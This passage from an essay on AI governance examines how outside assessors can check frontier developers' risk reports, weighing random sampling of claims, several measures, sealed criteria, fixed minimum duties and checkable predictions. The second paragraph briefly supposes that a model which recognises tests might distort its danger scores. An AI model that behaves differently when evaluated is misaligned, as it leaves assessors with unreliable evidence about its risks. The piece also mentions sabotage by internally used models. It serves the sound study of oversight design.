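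Random selection is useful when an assessor can examine only part of a report closely. Suppose a report makes 50 factual claims, three of them false. If the company suggests which five to check, it can steer the assessor away from all three. An assessor who draws five at random has a 28% chance of picking at least one false claim, and one who draws ten has about a 50% chance. This prevents the company from showing the assessor only its good evidence. But it does not reveal a danger that the company left out of the report, and even a 50% chance of discovery deters little if nothing happens to a company that misleads its assessor.

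Diversification, or relying on several measures, reduces the distortion from gaming in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The distortion is the sum of the squared weights, so it falls from 1 with a single measure of weight 1 to 0.25 with four measures of weight 0.25 each. The result assumes that a party has to game each measure separately. But a developer could lower all its danger scores at once by putting little effort into elicitation, and a model that recognised tests might distort all of them too.

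Choosing the criteria after a developer has submitted its model prevents the developer from fitting the model to them or submitting whichever version passes. It also allows whoever chooses the criteria to pick ones that give the answer they want. Anthropic gained this freedom in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. An outside assessor could limit the problem by writing down the criteria beforehand and leaving a sealed copy with a third party until the tests were over. The developer could not then prepare for the criteria, and the assessor could not change them to suit the result. A lenient assessor could still write lenient criteria, and a developer that has dealt with the same assessor for years may guess what the criteria are.

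### A floor that judgment can only raise

Another design sets minimum duties and lets an assessor demand more but never less. Anthropic's policy partly follows this design. The company commits to keeping protections at least as robust as its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do, and the trust can ask for reviews beyond the required ones. Williams and Freund suggest further minimums, such as a fixed level of staff or spending for the safety goals and board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

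A company cannot avoid a fixed minimum requirement by interpreting the criteria in its own favour. For example, if Anthropic's policy required an outside review of every Risk Report, the company could no longer avoid one by concluding that no model had crossed the threshold for automated research. The trust could still order additional reviews at its discretion.

A developer can still do only the minimum, as the chemical plant did with its checklist. It can also influence what the minimum is. Anthropic has a separate framework for meeting its legal duties, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework has no binding provisions on models used internally. Those are the models most relevant to sabotage and automated research. When a body inside the company has the power to raise the minimum, executives also have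 a reason to persuade that body not to use it. An outside assessor would be harder to persuade, but someone would have to give it that power.

### Reasons that can turn out wrong

Written reasons let later readers check a judgment against events. Anthropic had to revise its February verdict because the filters it had described were not running everywhere. If it had given only a rating of "low" without describing the safeguards behind it, nobody could have identified the error. Sharing the full report with 200 employees also helps to check its claims, since some of them may know that a claim is false and can report it anonymously. Written reasons also make it harder to invent a justification afterwards, but only if they are specific enough to be proven wrong.

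Catastrophes are too rare to provide much of a check on risk estimates. Suppose a company estimates the yearly risk at 1% when it is really 5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% if the company were right and 60% at the true risk, so that outcome would be only one and a half times as likely if the estimate were correct. By then the company would have replaced its models many times.

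An assessor can learn more from predictions that can be checked sooner. In February, a developer could state how many serious jailbreaks it expects outsiders to find by August, or how well its best model will do on a test that nobody has run yet. If it predicts two jailbreaks and outsiders find 20, it has misjudged its safeguards, whatever reasons it gave. The developer could protect itself by predicting only what it already knows, so someone else should choose the questions. Anthropic commissions an outside check roughly once a year on whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, but the check does not cover whether its judgments were right.
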